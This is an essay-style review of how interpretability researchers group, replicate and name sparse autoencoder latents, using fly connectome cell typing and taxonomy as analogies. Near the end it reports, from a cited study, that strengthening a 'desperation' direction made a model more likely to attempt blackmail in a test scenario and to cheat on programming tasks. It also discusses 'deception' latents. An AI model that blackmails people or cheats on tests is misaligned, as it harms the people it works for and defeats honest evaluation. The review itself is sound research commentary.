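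Two studies from 2026 found cases where grouping latents by joint activity gave different results from grouping them by direction. In Cao and colleagues' example, joint activity wrongly paired political words with time words, and comparing the latents' directions revealed the mistake. In Bhalla and colleagues' small test with colours, days and temperature, the correct groups came from joint activity rather than direction. Researchers therefore cannot settle every conflict by trusting the same criterion, as neuroscientists sometimes do when they give priority to genes.

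A disagreement can also mean that one criterion cannot detect the difference. *Causality is Key* compares this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, two latents may have the same effect on every prompt a researcher tries but different effects on an untested one. Type 25 in the retina is a reason not to lump such latents too soon.

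The base64 latents for letters and digits may present such a conflict, since they have different labels but perhaps the same effect. A probe trained on new base64 strings would probably separate letters from digits, but it might do so even in an untrained network, because they are different characters. It would be more useful to know whether the trained model treats letters and digits differently. In base64 that encodes random bytes, knowing that one character is a letter hardly helps predict whether the next one is, so the distinction may do little to improve the model's predictions. If the two latents have the same effect, a researcher who accepts any one criterion would split them, but one who requires all the criteria to agree would not.

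## Whether the same group turns up in another brain or training run

Even when several kinds of evidence agree on a group, they may all come from one animal or one dictionary. Researchers can classify the neurons of another brain, or retrain the autoencoder from another seed, to see whether the group turns up again. Neuroscientists have done this most thoroughly with fruit flies, because they have detailed wiring diagrams, called connectomes, of more than one fly brain.

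### Fly types as predictions

The hemibrain, the first large connectome of an adult fly brain, covered most of one side of a female's central brain. Its makers clustered the neurons by shape with the NBLAST program and reviewed the clusters by hand, which gave 5,235 types. They then clustered by connections over several rounds and split some types further, bringing the total to 5,620. Biologists already knew 389 of the types, but about 90% were new and came from one hemisphere of one animal.

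Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, treated each cell type as a prediction about a second brain and tested it in FlyWire, a connectome of another female fly's whole brain with 139,255 neurons. A type passed if they could find a distinct group of neurons with the same properties in both of FlyWire's hemispheres.

Researchers first warped the hemibrain neurons to fit the FlyWire brain so that they could view both sets together. They used NBLAST to compare the neurons' shapes with those of about 84,000 FlyWire neurons from the same region. They then looked at the best-scoring candidates on screen and accepted only the matches they were confident about.

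With these matches, Schlegel and colleagues could also compare connections. If a neuron has 30 synapses (points of contact) with a partner in one brain, a researcher can look for the same connection in another brain only after identifying the partner there. Schlegel and colleagues therefore counted each neuron's synapses with every type already matched in all three hemispheres and compared the counts. They used this comparison to settle difficult cases and to confirm every merger or split.

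| Result for the 5,235 types based on shape | Share |
|---|---|
| Found again as proposed | 56% |
| Found again after merging with another type | 7% |
| Found again after splitting | 5% |
| Not found again | 32% |

Some types needed merging because the hemibrain team had chosen to split in doubtful cases. Others needed splitting, for example because a branch that distinguished the neurons lay outside the imaged part of the brain.

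Missing branches also explain some of the types that Schlegel and colleagues could not find again, but probably not most. They often found chains of similar types, in which A resembles B, B resembles C and C resembles D, but A and D clearly differ. As with the gradients among mouse neurons, they could not locate the boundaries between neighbours, and lumping the whole chain together would have lost a real difference.

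Other types had wrongly combined neurons from different types. Suppose neurons 1, 2 and 3 belong to one type and 4, 5 and 6 to another, but the first survey groups 1 with 2 and 4, and 3 with 5 and 6. Merging the two groups would put all six neurons in one type and lose the distinction. The hemibrain team had expected to correct excessive splitting by merging types later, but merging cannot correct this kind of error.

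Individual neurons were much easier to find again than types. Schlegel and colleagues estimated, from a sample they checked by hand, that 99% of hemibrain neurons have a very similar neuron in FlyWire. About a third of the proposed types had no counterpart there.

Schlegel and colleagues found a much smaller share of the finer, connection-based types again, only 14%. The figure is low partly because they normally stopped at the broader type once the finer ones proved hard to reproduce. The finer types may also be fragile because weak connections often don't recur in another brain. If two types were connected by a single synapse in the hemibrain, the connection appeared in both FlyWire hemispheres only 16% of the time, whereas connections of more than ten synapses recurred over 90% of the time. A researcher who repeatedly splits one brain's neurons by their connections can easily end up using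 connections that only that brain has.

### Types that need more than one brain

Schlegel and colleagues then proposed a new definition, under which neurons form a type if each one resembles its counterparts in a second brain more closely than any other neuron in its own. To apply it, they clustered the neurons from all three hemispheres together and took as types the smallest clusters in the tree that contained neurons from every hemisphere in roughly equal numbers.

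This rule lets Schlegel and colleagues cut each branch of the tree at a different height, wherever the clusters below the cut would no longer contain a balanced set of neurons. For example, each hemisphere has six neurons of a type called AOTU063. They form one cluster when grouped by shape but two when grouped by connections, and each of the two has the same number of neurons from every hemisphere. The researchers therefore concluded that the type should be split.

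Balanced clusters can also arise by chance. Suppose each hemisphere has two neurons of one type, with only random differences among them, and an algorithm divides them all into two equal groups. With two hemispheres, the four neurons can be divided in three ways, two of which put one neuron from each hemisphere in each group. If all divisions are equally likely, this false split will look consistent 67% of the time, falling to 40% with three hemispheres and 23% with four. Schlegel and colleagues recommend using at least three hemispheres, and they also reviewed their clusters by hand.

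They tried the definition on 897 neurons from the fan-shaped body, part of the fly's navigation centre. Ignoring the hemibrain types, they obtained 114 types, compared with 146 in the hemibrain. Of the 114, 44% matched a hemibrain type exactly, 12% merged several, and 11% came from splitting one. The other 33% recombined neurons from different hemibrain types.

For brain regions outside the hemibrain, they had only FlyWire's two hemispheres. To test how reliable types based on two hemispheres are, they repeated the analysis with and without the hemibrain in regions where they had all three. About 70% of the two-hemisphere types stayed the same or needed only a simple merger or split when the third was added.

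Two hemispheres of one brain also share a genome and an upbringing. One type of neuron in the mushroom body, a centre for learning, is almost twice as numerous in FlyWire as in the hemibrain. The excess appears in both FlyWire hemispheres, so comparing them would not have shown that the number was unusual. Poor nutrition in the larva can increase the number of these neurons, and Schlegel and colleagues suggest that diet may have contributed. A rule that requires roughly equal numbers from each hemisphere across the two brains could reject a type like this one, even though it exists in both.

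### More fly connectomes

A third fly brain has since provided another test. In *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) mapped the whole central nervous system of a male and sorted its 166,691 neurons into 11,691 types. FlyWire has 8,453 types, but the new total includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so the higher count does not mean that they split the brain more finely.

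Berg and colleagues conclude that the definitions of fly cell types are converging. They revised the types of about 4% of FlyWire neurons, whereas the earlier comparison changed over 44% of hemibrain types. The drop is encouraging, but the first figure counts neurons and the second counts types. A type may contain one neuron or hundreds, so 4% of neurons could belong to a much larger or smaller share of the types. Several researchers worked on both comparisons and started from the existing types, which makes agreement more likely than if another team had classified the male brain from scratch.

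*Uncovering Sex Differences in the Drosophila Ventral Nerve Cord Through Connectome Alignment* (Matsliah, Salmon and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable view of connections as evidence. The researchers matched neurons between nerve cords using only their wiring. Their algorithm first pairs the neurons one to one so that the two wiring diagrams overlap as much as possible. But 34% of the types shared by two male nerve cords had different numbers of neurons in each cord, so a strict pairing must match some neurons with the wrong type. The researchers therefore let a neuron switch to a different counterpart if its connections fitted better.

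Wiring and shape suggested different types for 2,899 neurons. A member of the team reviewed these cases and preferred the wiring match in about 75% of them and the shape match in about 22%. This does not contradict the 14% figure for the hemibrain, because wiring can be good evidence for finding a neuron's counterpart in another animal, as Matsliah and colleagues used it, and still be poor evidence for drawing finer boundaries within one animal, as the hemibrain team used it.

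### Matching latents from different seeds

Latents have no fixed order, so the twelfth latent in one dictionary need not correspond to the twelfth in another. Researchers instead match latents by direction, and usually count two as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, meaning an angle of at most about 46 degrees.

Two random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would almost never have a cosine similarity as high as 0.7, but 0.7 is still a fairly loose standard for calling two latents the same feature. At that similarity, only 49% of one direction's squared length lies along the other. Two latents can also both match a third while being at right angles to each other, much like the types at opposite ends of a chain in the fly brain.

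Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a stricter rule. They paired the latents of two dictionaries one to one to maximize average similarity, first using the latents' directions and then using the encoder weights that determine when each latent is active. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner both times and both similarities were at least 0.7.

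Two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each, trained on the small open language model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. Both training runs used the same text in the same order, and only the random starting weights differed. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30%.

Paulo and Belrose compared nine Pythia dictionaries and found that about 35% of the latents in an average dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

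Some of the unmatched latents had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its closest match in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. A researcher who had trained only the other dictionary might not have found a latent for these abbreviations. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up a network's activity, not a complete list of the features it uses.

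Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each latent recurs. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2, again with the same text in the same order. For latent *i* in one run, with direction **d**ᵢ, they calculated

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

Each latent's score is the share of the other 95 runs that contain at least one match for it. A latent counted as stable if its share was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%. In this setting, about 52% of latents were stable, 10% were unstable, and the remaining 38% were in between. The average share across all latents was about 75%.

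The share of unstable latents fell with longer training but levelled off at about 8%. The autoencoder's design mattered more. These autoencoders kept only the 64 strongest latents on each input. Others, trained with an ordinary sparsity penalty, had less than 1% unstable latents, but their reconstructions were less accurate.

Gerasimov and colleagues also repeated the test on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few latents were stable and most were unstable, although many still had labels that scored well. Agreement between runs therefore depends on the underlying network, which makes it a useful addition to label scores.

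### Regions that recur when latents do not

A latent that does not recur in another run may still reflect something the network represents. Suppose twenty features have directions in the same plane. An autoencoder could cover the plane with many different sets of directions and reconstruct the activations about equally well. Different runs would then learn different directions spanning the same plane. The latents that tile a circle, described earlier, can vary between runs in the same way.

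Gerasimov and colleagues simulated this case with 32-dimensional data built from 100 known features. Eighty of the features had unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The latents for the 80 unrelated features recurred in nearly every run. Those for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, although the plane they covered was similar from run to run.

In GPT-2, the unstable latents also shared a region. Gerasimov and colleagues measured effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of directions occupies. It was about 620 of the 768 dimensions for stable latents and between 450 and 500 for the same number of unstable ones. The main dimensions of this region in one run also described the unstable latents of other runs well.

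A region of 450 dimensions is still large, so a researcher who knows that a latent lies in it knows little about what the latent represents. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results suggest a possible mechanism but do not prove that it produces every unstable latent. If they are right, a researcher could report the shared region as a finding about the network and treat the individual latents as one of several ways to divide it. The fan-shaped body is a similar case, because both brains had the same neurons but a third of the new types recombined the old ones.

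Gerasimov and colleagues also built dictionaries from the latents that recurred most often. They pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 with the highest recurrence. After brief further training, these dictionaries reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary ones and had fewer unstable latents. But the training also made some of the chosen latents less reproducible. Training optimizes only for reconstruction, which directions that seldom recur can still improve.

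### Predicting stability from one run

Training dozens of autoencoders takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from a single run which latents would recur. They trained three dictionaries of 8,192 latents each on Pythia-70M, with 64 latents active on each input. A latent counted as stable if it had a match in both other runs and unstable if it had a match in neither. They excluded latents with only one match and latents that were rarely active.

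The researchers then fitted a simple classifier to six measurements of each latent, including how often it is active and how much the reconstruction error rises when it is removed. Given one stable and one unstable latent, the classifier ranked the stable one higher 86.9% of the time, compared with 61.0% when it used only how often each latent was active. These figures may be too optimistic for ordinary use, because the researchers excluded borderline latents, which are probably the hardest to classify.

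The best single predictor of whether a latent would recur in another run was crowding, the average similarity between its direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Latents in crowded regions were more likely to recur. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought every run would have to learn the same isolated directions but could learn different ones in crowded regions.

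Crowding could have made false matches more likely, since another run would probably have some direction close to a crowded latent. Lim and colleagues tested this by comparing when matched latents were active, and found a median correlation of 0.90. A latent's activity had almost no correlation with that of its second-best match. The agreement between matched latents was strongest in the most crowded regions, so most of the matches are probably real.

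This result and the finding that unstable latents occupy fewer dimensions can both be true. The finding about dimensions is based on effective rank, which describes a whole set of latents, whereas crowding depends only on a latent's closest neighbours. Unstable latents could share a region of 450 dimensions and still be far apart within it.

The classifier also worked on larger Pythia models without new stability labels. On GPT-2, it performed worse than chance until the researchers rescaled the measurements to suit that model. The classifier can suggest which latents to trust when a second run is too expensive, but its predictions cannot replace an actual replication.

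### Why the percentages are not comparable

| Study | What the researchers classified | Test for recurrence | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlegel and colleagues | 5,235 fly cell types | found unchanged in both hemispheres of a second brain | 56% |
| Paulo and Belrose | 131,000 latents, Llama 3 8B | same partner by direction and encoder weights in one other run | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | 32,768 latents, Pythia-160M | same as above | 42% |
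| Gerasimov and colleagues | 16,384 latents, GPT-2 | similar direction in at least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | 8,192 latents, Pythia-70M | similar direction in both of two other runs | 64% |

The number of runs alone can greatly change the results in this table, so they don't show that Pythia-70M has more reproducible features than Llama 3, or that fly types are about as reliable as GPT-2 latents. Suppose a latent has a 90% chance of recurring in any other run. It would pass a test that requires a match in two other runs 81% of the time, but a test that requires a match in at least 95% of 95 runs only about 3% of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues' data could be reported as 75%, the average recurrence, or 52%, the share of stable latents.

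The share of latents found to be stable also depends on whether inactive latents are counted. When Lim and colleagues allowed 256 latents to be active on each input, 69% of the latents were never active. Only 3.4% of all latents were stable, compared with about 16% of the active ones.

Training choices can change the result even for the same layer of the same model. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, also studied the third layer of Pythia-70M. Fewer than 10% of their latents had a similar direction in another run, compared with 64% for Lim and colleagues. Jedryszek and Crook's dictionaries were twice as wide, which may have contributed to the difference. Training length may also have contributed, because the share of stable latents in Lim and colleagues' runs rose steeply as training continued.

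Jedryszek and Crook then added a small penalty on the autoencoder's weights. Under Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule, the share of live latents that recurred rose from less than 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also eliminated most of the latents. In one setting, 1,699 remained, compared with 16,384 without it. The language model was the same both times, so the low agreement without the penalty did not mean that the model lacked reproducible features.

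The surviving latents also seemed somewhat more useful. When Jedryszek and Crook strengthened a latent, the model's text changed as the label suggested 13.0% of the time with the penalty and 6.3% without it. But they tested only latents with usable labels, which left out 115 of the 300 sampled from the penalised dictionary. If those 115 count as failures, the 13.0% drops to 8.0%.

### When an artefact repeats

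A result can recur because the method produces the same error each time. For example, if leaf lengths are evenly spread, *k*-means with two clusters would split them near the middle on every shrub, so the two groups would replicate almost perfectly. Recurrence shows that the data and the method together lead to one solution, which may be due to the method.

Autoencoders have a similar problem, because the incentive for absorption is the same for every seed. The latent for S-words could miss "short" in run after run, and the "blue square" latent could recur in every wide dictionary. Testing a network with random weights does not rule this out, because that network has not learned the features that the autoencoder absorbs or combines.

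Replication at a fixed dictionary width cannot settle the dispute over base64 either. The broad latent might recur in every narrow dictionary and the three more specific latents in every wide one, in which case the lumper and the splitter could both say that their groups replicate.

Schlegel and colleagues' definition avoids this problem in flies by using recurrence to choose the resolution. Researchers could try the same with latents, by pooling several runs and looking for the smallest clusters with a latent from each run. But researchers choose the number of latents, so they can always train wider dictionaries and look for smaller clusters. In flies, a type cannot be smaller than one neuron per hemisphere, and 59% of the types that Schlegel and colleagues matched are already that small.

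A group's failure to recur is also weak evidence that it isn't real. Paulo and Belrose's latent for country abbreviations was easy to interpret even though the other run had no match for it. Schlegel and colleagues might have found some of the missing fly cell types if the hemibrain had included whole neurons.

### A second seed and a second model

Training an autoencoder from a new seed is more like clustering the same fly's neurons again than studying a second fly. The language model stays the same, and in these studies the text and its order usually did too. Lim and colleagues warn that the shared order probably makes latents easier to match. A second run can therefore show that a latent does not depend on the autoencoder's starting weights, but not whether another order of the same text would produce it.

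The closest equivalent of a second fly is a second language model, trained from a different random starting point. A feature that appears in both is less likely to be an accident of one model's training. The comparison is harder, though, because separately trained models can represent the same thing in different directions. Lim and colleagues showed how much this matters by randomly rotating one of their dictionaries. The rotated latents kept the same arrangement relative to one another, but none still matched the other dictionary at 0.7.

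Researchers can instead give both models the same text and compare when the latents are active. Lim and colleagues cite 2024 work by Lan and colleagues that found similar feature spaces in different language models, especially in the middle layers. This supports the idea that models share features, but similarity between whole spaces does not show which latent corresponds to which. The success of Lim and colleagues' classifier on larger models shows that stable latents have similar measurements in different models, but those latents could still stand for different things.

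Two models may also have matching latents only because they processed the same text. Even two untrained models could each have a latent that is active on the word "the", and their activity would match perfectly. Researchers therefore need to compare trained models with untrained ones here too, and to check whether strengthening the matched latents has similar effects. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that latents with matching activity may still have different causal roles.

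A feature can also be real in one model and absent from another. Berg and colleagues found 262 types of neuron only in the male fly and 69 only in females. A biologist who required every male type to recur in a female brain would wrongly reject all 262. Similarly, a model trained mainly on computer code may have features that a model trained on novels lacks. Checking a second model is a good test of whether a feature is common to language models, but experiments on the original model are more informative about whether that model uses it.

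## How to name groups that may later be merged or split

Researchers usually have to name groups before they know which ones will last. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* (Scheffer, Xu and colleagues, 2020) names over 5,000 types of neuron in the hemibrain, a dataset from one fly brain. A later team could not find about a third of these types in a second brain. Scheffer, Xu and colleagues had expected revisions, so when they could not tell whether two similar groups were one type or two, they gave them separate names.

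If researchers name two groups Type 1 and Type 2, and someone later shows that the groups are the same, they can call all the neurons Type 1, stop using the other name, and publish a lookup table that records the change. Earlier results about Type 2 still count, as results about some of the neurons in Type 1. But if the researchers had used one name for both groups, and someone later showed that the groups differ, nobody could tell whether an earlier study examined one group, the other, or a mixture.

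Splitting was the right choice for PEN1 and PEN2, two kinds of neuron in the fly's navigation centre. They have almost the same shape, but they receive different inputs, and experiments have found that their activity differs too. A paper that called both "PEN" would be hard to use now.

### What extra names cost

Splitting leaves fewer neurons under each name. In one region of the fly brain, Scheffer and colleagues sorted 1,276 neurons into 629 types, or about two neurons per type. If 40 recordings from one type give an average with a standard error of 1, dividing them equally among four types leaves 10 recordings each and doubles the standard error of each average. If the four types are really one, the split has reduced precision without any benefit.

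Researchers who split one neuron type into two can't generalise from one to the other. If they discover that Type 1 responds to sugar, they have no reason to assume the same of Type 2 and must repeat the experiment. Until someone merges the types, a reader who searches for one name will miss papers about the other.

Biologists call it taxonomic inflation when taxonomists increase the number of species by promoting subspecies to species, without anyone discovering a new organism. This can affect conservation, because each new species has a smaller population than the old one and is more likely to qualify as threatened. Counts of latents could mislead in a similar way, since a wide dictionary may have thirty latents whose labels mention dishonesty where a narrow one had three.

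The argument for splitting also depends on the name being the only record of what a study examined. If researchers keep a record of each neuron, they can divide a lumped type later and reassign the old results. These records also help when a revision recombines neurons from several types, because a table matching old type names to new ones cannot represent that change.

Biologists cannot repeat an experiment on a dead fly, but interpretability researchers can keep a language model and the texts it processed indefinitely. Anyone who has both can run the texts through a wider dictionary years later and see which new latents are active on each. The case for splitting when unsure is therefore weaker for features, unless a company has withdrawn the model or a paper reports only a label and a percentage.

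### How far experts agree on names

A lookup table is useful only if people apply its names to the same things, and neuroscientists often do not. *New insights into the classification and nomenclature of cortical GABAergic interneurons* (DeFelipe, López-Cruz and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of the "double bouquet cell", an inhibitory neuron of the cortex. Some researchers use the name for any neuron with two opposite tufts of dendrites. Others use it for neurons whose axons descend in a tight bundle like a horse's tail, and these do not always have two tufts. DeFelipe and colleagues proposed calling the second group "horse-tail cells" and using words for dendrites only as descriptions, not as names.

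They then tested how well experts agree. Participants used a website to classify 320 inhibitory neurons from six species, including mice, cats and humans. The site showed a drawing of each neuron and, for 241 of them, a three-dimensional model that participants could rotate. It also gave the species, brain area and cortical layer where known, and a help page defined nine types. Participants who thought none fitted could choose "other" and supply a different name.

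Mihaljević, Benavides-Piccione and colleagues (2019) published the answers in *Classification of GABAergic interneurons by leading neuroscientists*. Of the 48 experts who took part, 42 classified every neuron, which gave 13,440 decisions about type. Agreement was high for chandelier and Martinotti cells but low for most other types, such as large basket cells. *Towards a supervised classification of neocortical interneuron morphologies* adds that experts agreed less on Martinotti cells than on chandelier cells, whose axons form distinctive vertical rows.

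The experts also supplied 251 different names of their own. Most had no definition, and one expert assigned 38 neurons to a type that had neither a name nor a definition. Faults in the material may explain some of the disagreement, since ten neurons appeared upside down and 43 were listed under the wrong brain area.

The experts were much more consistent with themselves than with each other. Mihaljević and colleagues compared four participants' answers with labels those participants had given in earlier papers, and 91 of 104 matched. The sample was small, and the comparison was lenient because it counted three kinds of basket cell as one. Still, it suggests that each expert may use a name consistently but mean something different by it than other experts do.

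The same could happen with latents. If one language model labels a latent "deception" ten times in a row, this shows only that the model is consistent. Researchers would learn more by giving the same passages to several people and to language models from different companies. Agreement would probably be good on base64, which is as easy to recognise as a chandelier cell, and worse on abstract labels.

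### Specimens, identifiers and aliases

Taxonomists attach each species name to one preserved specimen, called the type specimen. When they split a species, the old name stays with the part that includes this specimen, and the other parts get different names. When they merge two species, they normally keep the older name, and nobody may reuse the other for something else. The rules for genera are similar. In 1903 Elmer Riggs decided that *Brontosaurus*, named in 1879, was the same genus as *Apatosaurus*, named in 1877, so *Brontosaurus* fell out of use. When Emanuel Tschopp and colleagues separated the two again in 2015, the name *Brontosaurus* was still available.

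A feature label could have a type specimen too, such as a saved passage with one token marked. But dozens of latents are active on a token, so the researcher would also have to save the latent's direction. In a new dictionary, the label would go to the latent that is active on the saved passage and has the most similar direction. If no latent had a similar enough direction, researchers would not use the label for that dictionary. A type specimen also doesn't determine how far a group extends. If the specimen for "deception" were a passage in which a salesman lies to a customer, researchers would still have to decide whether lies in fiction count.

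Neuroscientists have no type specimens for cell types and increasingly rely on identifiers. Miller, Gouwens and colleagues (2020), in *Common cell type nomenclature for the mammalian brain*, give every cluster a permanent code and treat its names as aliases, which can change. The code CS201912131_40, for example, identifies cluster 40 in the first classification registered on 13 December 2019 without describing its cells. An earlier version of the scheme, the Allen Institute's *Cell Type Nomenclature*, avoids defining "cell type name", calling it "a charged term that has different meanings for different people".

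A cluster can have three kinds of alias. The preferred alias is the name in the original paper, the aligned alias is a shared name for matching clusters in different studies, and there can be any number of additional ones. Researchers can record who assigned an alias and where the cluster was first reported. The same fields would suit a latent, as in this comparison with a made-up one:

| Field | A cluster of human neurons | A latent |
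|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CS201912131_40 | model A, layer 20, dictionary 3, latent 5112 |
| Name in the original paper | Inh L1-6 SST NPY | "deception" |
| Shared name | Sst Chodl | blank until someone finds a match |
| Source of the name | a person | a language model that read 20 passages |

Researchers can leave the shared name blank, as Miller and colleagues sometimes do. When they compared clusters by gene expression, those of the rare "Sst Chodl" neurons matched well across mice, marmosets and humans. But when they grouped human cells by chemical marks on DNA, one cluster corresponded to seven gene-expression clusters, only one of which was Sst Chodl. They gave that cluster no shared name and listed the codes of the seven clusters instead. A latent that matches several latents in another dictionary could be recorded the same way.

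Identifiers are useful because local names are hard to compare. *The Neuron Phenotype Ontology* describes two laboratories that marked cells using the same genetic line of mice. One called the cells "SST" and the other "Sst-IRES-FlpO", so a search for matching labels would have missed the connection. One name can also have several meanings. When Scheffer and colleagues collected existing names for fly neurons, they found that "LN" could mean a neuron of the body clock, a local neuron in the smell system, or a neuron in the navigation centre. They had to change some well-known names to remove the conflicts, and recorded the old ones in a notes field.

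They also tested which property would make the most stable name. Many hemibrain neurons extend beyond the imaged part of the brain, so a name could become wrong once someone saw the whole cell. The team took microscope images of complete neurons from about 500 types, named each neuron by several rules, and checked whether the name changed when they used only the part inside the hemibrain. Naming a neuron after the region where it takes up the most space gave the most consistent names. Rules based on synapses did worse, partly because many output synapses lay outside the imaged part.

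Researchers could test labels for latents this way before publishing them, by writing one label from web pages and another from books or conversations and checking whether the two agree. If a latent is labelled "deception" based on novels but "denial" based on customer complaints, neither label is ready for general use.

### Ranks and aggregates

A name can also show which broader group something belongs to. Scheffer and colleagues gave neurons of nearly identical shape but different connections names such as FB2F_a, FB2F_b and FB2F_c. A lumper can ignore the final letter that a splitter uses, and the name FB2F still works if later evidence removes the distinction.

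Botanists do something similar with brambles. Someone who cannot or does not want to identify the exact species writes *Rubus fruticosus* agg., where "agg." is short for "aggregate". The abbreviation shows readers that the record covers many species, so the recorder can lump them openly. A researcher who suspects that a latent mixes several things could likewise label it "deception (aggregate)".

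Suffixes suit latents less well than neurons, because a latent in a wide dictionary can have several broader relatives. The "blue square" latent would have to be both "blue_a" and "square_a". Leask and colleagues allowed for this in their stitching experiments by linking all latents with similar enough directions and swapping each linked set as a whole. This amounts to a lookup table in which an entry may have several latents on either side. The table also needs entries with one side empty, for latents such as "make sure" that have no close match in the narrower dictionary.

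### Committees and shared lists

For many years, ornithologists used several world lists of birds that differed on which populations were species. A committee has now merged most of them. According to *AviList*, the first version of the unified list was published on 11 June 2025 with 11,131 species, and the committee resolved over 1,000 disagreements about species. Two of the older lists, the IOC World Bird List and the Clements Checklist, have stopped making their own taxonomic changes. AviList notes that the team behind another list, Howard & Moore, chose not to join.

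The committee merged the Striated Swallow into the species *Cecropis daurica*, but made the red-rumped swallows of Africa and of Europe two separate species. The name *Cecropis daurica* therefore covers different birds before and after the change, so a reader needs to know which list an author followed. Older records filed under the lumped name can still be separated if they include a location, because location defines the split. For example, an observer who recorded a European bird under the old name can move the record to the new European species.

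AviList's *A Unified Global Checklist of the World’s Birds* promises yearly revisions and reasons for its decisions in controversial cases. Neuroscientists have found it harder to agree. At a 2005 meeting in Petilla, Spain, they settled on standard terms for the properties of inhibitory neurons, but not on a list of types. *Multimodal cortical neuronal cell type classification* says the result "failed to live up to expectations". Yuste and colleagues think this was partly because researchers then had data on at most hundreds of neurons. They recommend a committee that would publish numbered releases, as geneticists do for genomes, possibly with separate versions for lumpers and splitters.

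A committee could maintain definitions of a few dozen words that matter for safety, such as "deception", with test passages for each. These definitions would outlast any particular dictionary. The committee could not review every latent, because one dictionary for one layer can have over 100,000, about ten times the number of bird species, and a company may replace the language model before the review is finished. The Petilla meeting suggests that agreeing on terms is easier than agreeing on what the units are, and that agreed terms do not by themselves produce a classification.

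### When one "deception" latent becomes three

In a hypothetical example, a researcher finds a latent in a narrow dictionary that is active when a character in a novel lies, when someone accuses a politician of lying, and sometimes when the model itself says something false. An automatic labeller calls it "deception". The latent is active in 120 of 1,000 conversations. After the company fine-tunes the model, it is active in only 60.

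Someone then trains a wider dictionary, in which three latents replace the old one. To keep the arithmetic simple, no conversation activates more than one of them:

| Latent in the wider dictionary | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Lying in fiction | 70 | 12 |
| Accusations of lying | 40 | 38 |
| The model's own false statements | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 120 | 60 |

Users asked the fine-tuned model for fewer stories, which explains almost the whole decrease. The researcher can now check the claims made under the old label:

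| Earlier claim | After the split |
|---|---|
| The latent is active in 12% of conversations | still true |
| Its activity halved after fine-tuning | still true |
| Strengthening it makes the model say more false things | still true, but any of the three parts might be responsible |
| The model deceives people in 12% of conversations | unsupported |
| Fine-tuning made the model more honest | unsupported |

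The three surviving claims are about a particular latent and would still be true if its label were "latent 5112". The other two depended on the word "deception". If the original paper had used an identifier throughout, readers could easily have told the two kinds of claim apart. The researcher could divide the 120 conversations among the three new latents only because someone had saved the conversations.

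Starting with three labels would have avoided the false claims but made changes harder to detect. The latent for the model's own false statements is active in just ten conversations, so even a drop to six could easily be chance. A lookup table also couldn't always restore the broad count. The counts for two fly neuron types can simply be added because each neuron has one type, but more than one latent can be active in the same conversation. If some conversations contained both a story and an accusation, adding the counts would include them twice. Someone who knew only the three counts, 70, 40 and 10, could tell only that the broad latent's total was between 70 and 120. The hemibrain team's argument about merging therefore applies less well to latents, and researchers need records of individual conversations whether they lump or split.

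Absorption could also change a label's meaning without anyone deciding to change it. The wider dictionary might have a broad latent that looks very similar to the old one and keeps the label "deception", but misses every false statement by the model. This is a good reason to tie labels to a specific dictionary, as bird names are tied to an edition of a list.

Even "the model's own false statements" may be too broad a label. A model that gives the wrong capital of Australia because it learned the wrong one has made a mistake. To call the statement deceptive, a researcher would at least need evidence that the model represents the right answer, such as the model reliably giving that answer when asked in other ways.

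### Mental words as labels

Labels such as "deception", "fear" and "desire" invite conclusions about what a model wants and whether anyone should trust it, whereas a wrong label for base64 text would mislead only a few specialists. The computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised the use of such loaded names in programs in his 1976 paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. He argued that a programmer who names a procedure "UNDERSTAND" may persuade himself that it understands. He suggested calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether the program still seemed to understand.

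Cameron Berg, Diogo de Lucena and Judd Rosenblatt (2025) ran an experiment whose interpretation depends heavily on such labels. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, they prompted models to attend to their own processing and asked whether the models had any experience. One open model claimed experience more often when they suppressed latents labelled with deception and role-play, and less often when they strengthened those latents.

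If the latents stand for deception, one could infer that the model's usual denials are insincere. If they stand for something broader, such as a style of answering learned in training, the result is little evidence about sincerity. The researchers also found that suppressing the same latents made the model's answers to ordinary factual questions more truthful. This supports a label connected with honesty, but it does not show that the model believes it has experiences. Researchers could test the label by splitting the latents further and repeating the experiment with each part.

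Mental words can also be the most useful labels available. Researchers at Anthropic looked for directions that represent emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026). When they strengthened the direction for desperation, the model was more likely to attempt blackmail in a test scenario and to cheat on programming tasks. A person who read the label "desperation" might have predicted this, but the label "direction 88" would have given them no idea what to test. "Desperation" also connects behaviours that otherwise have little in common, which counts in its favour by the standard of a natural category.

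The researchers call these patterns "functional emotions" and say the patterns do not imply that the model feels anything. This qualification separates what they tested, the patterns' effects on behaviour, from what they did not test, whether the model has feelings. Headline writers may leave it out, but they would also leave out a more technical term, and a term that hid the resemblance to desperation could make readers overlook a real risk.

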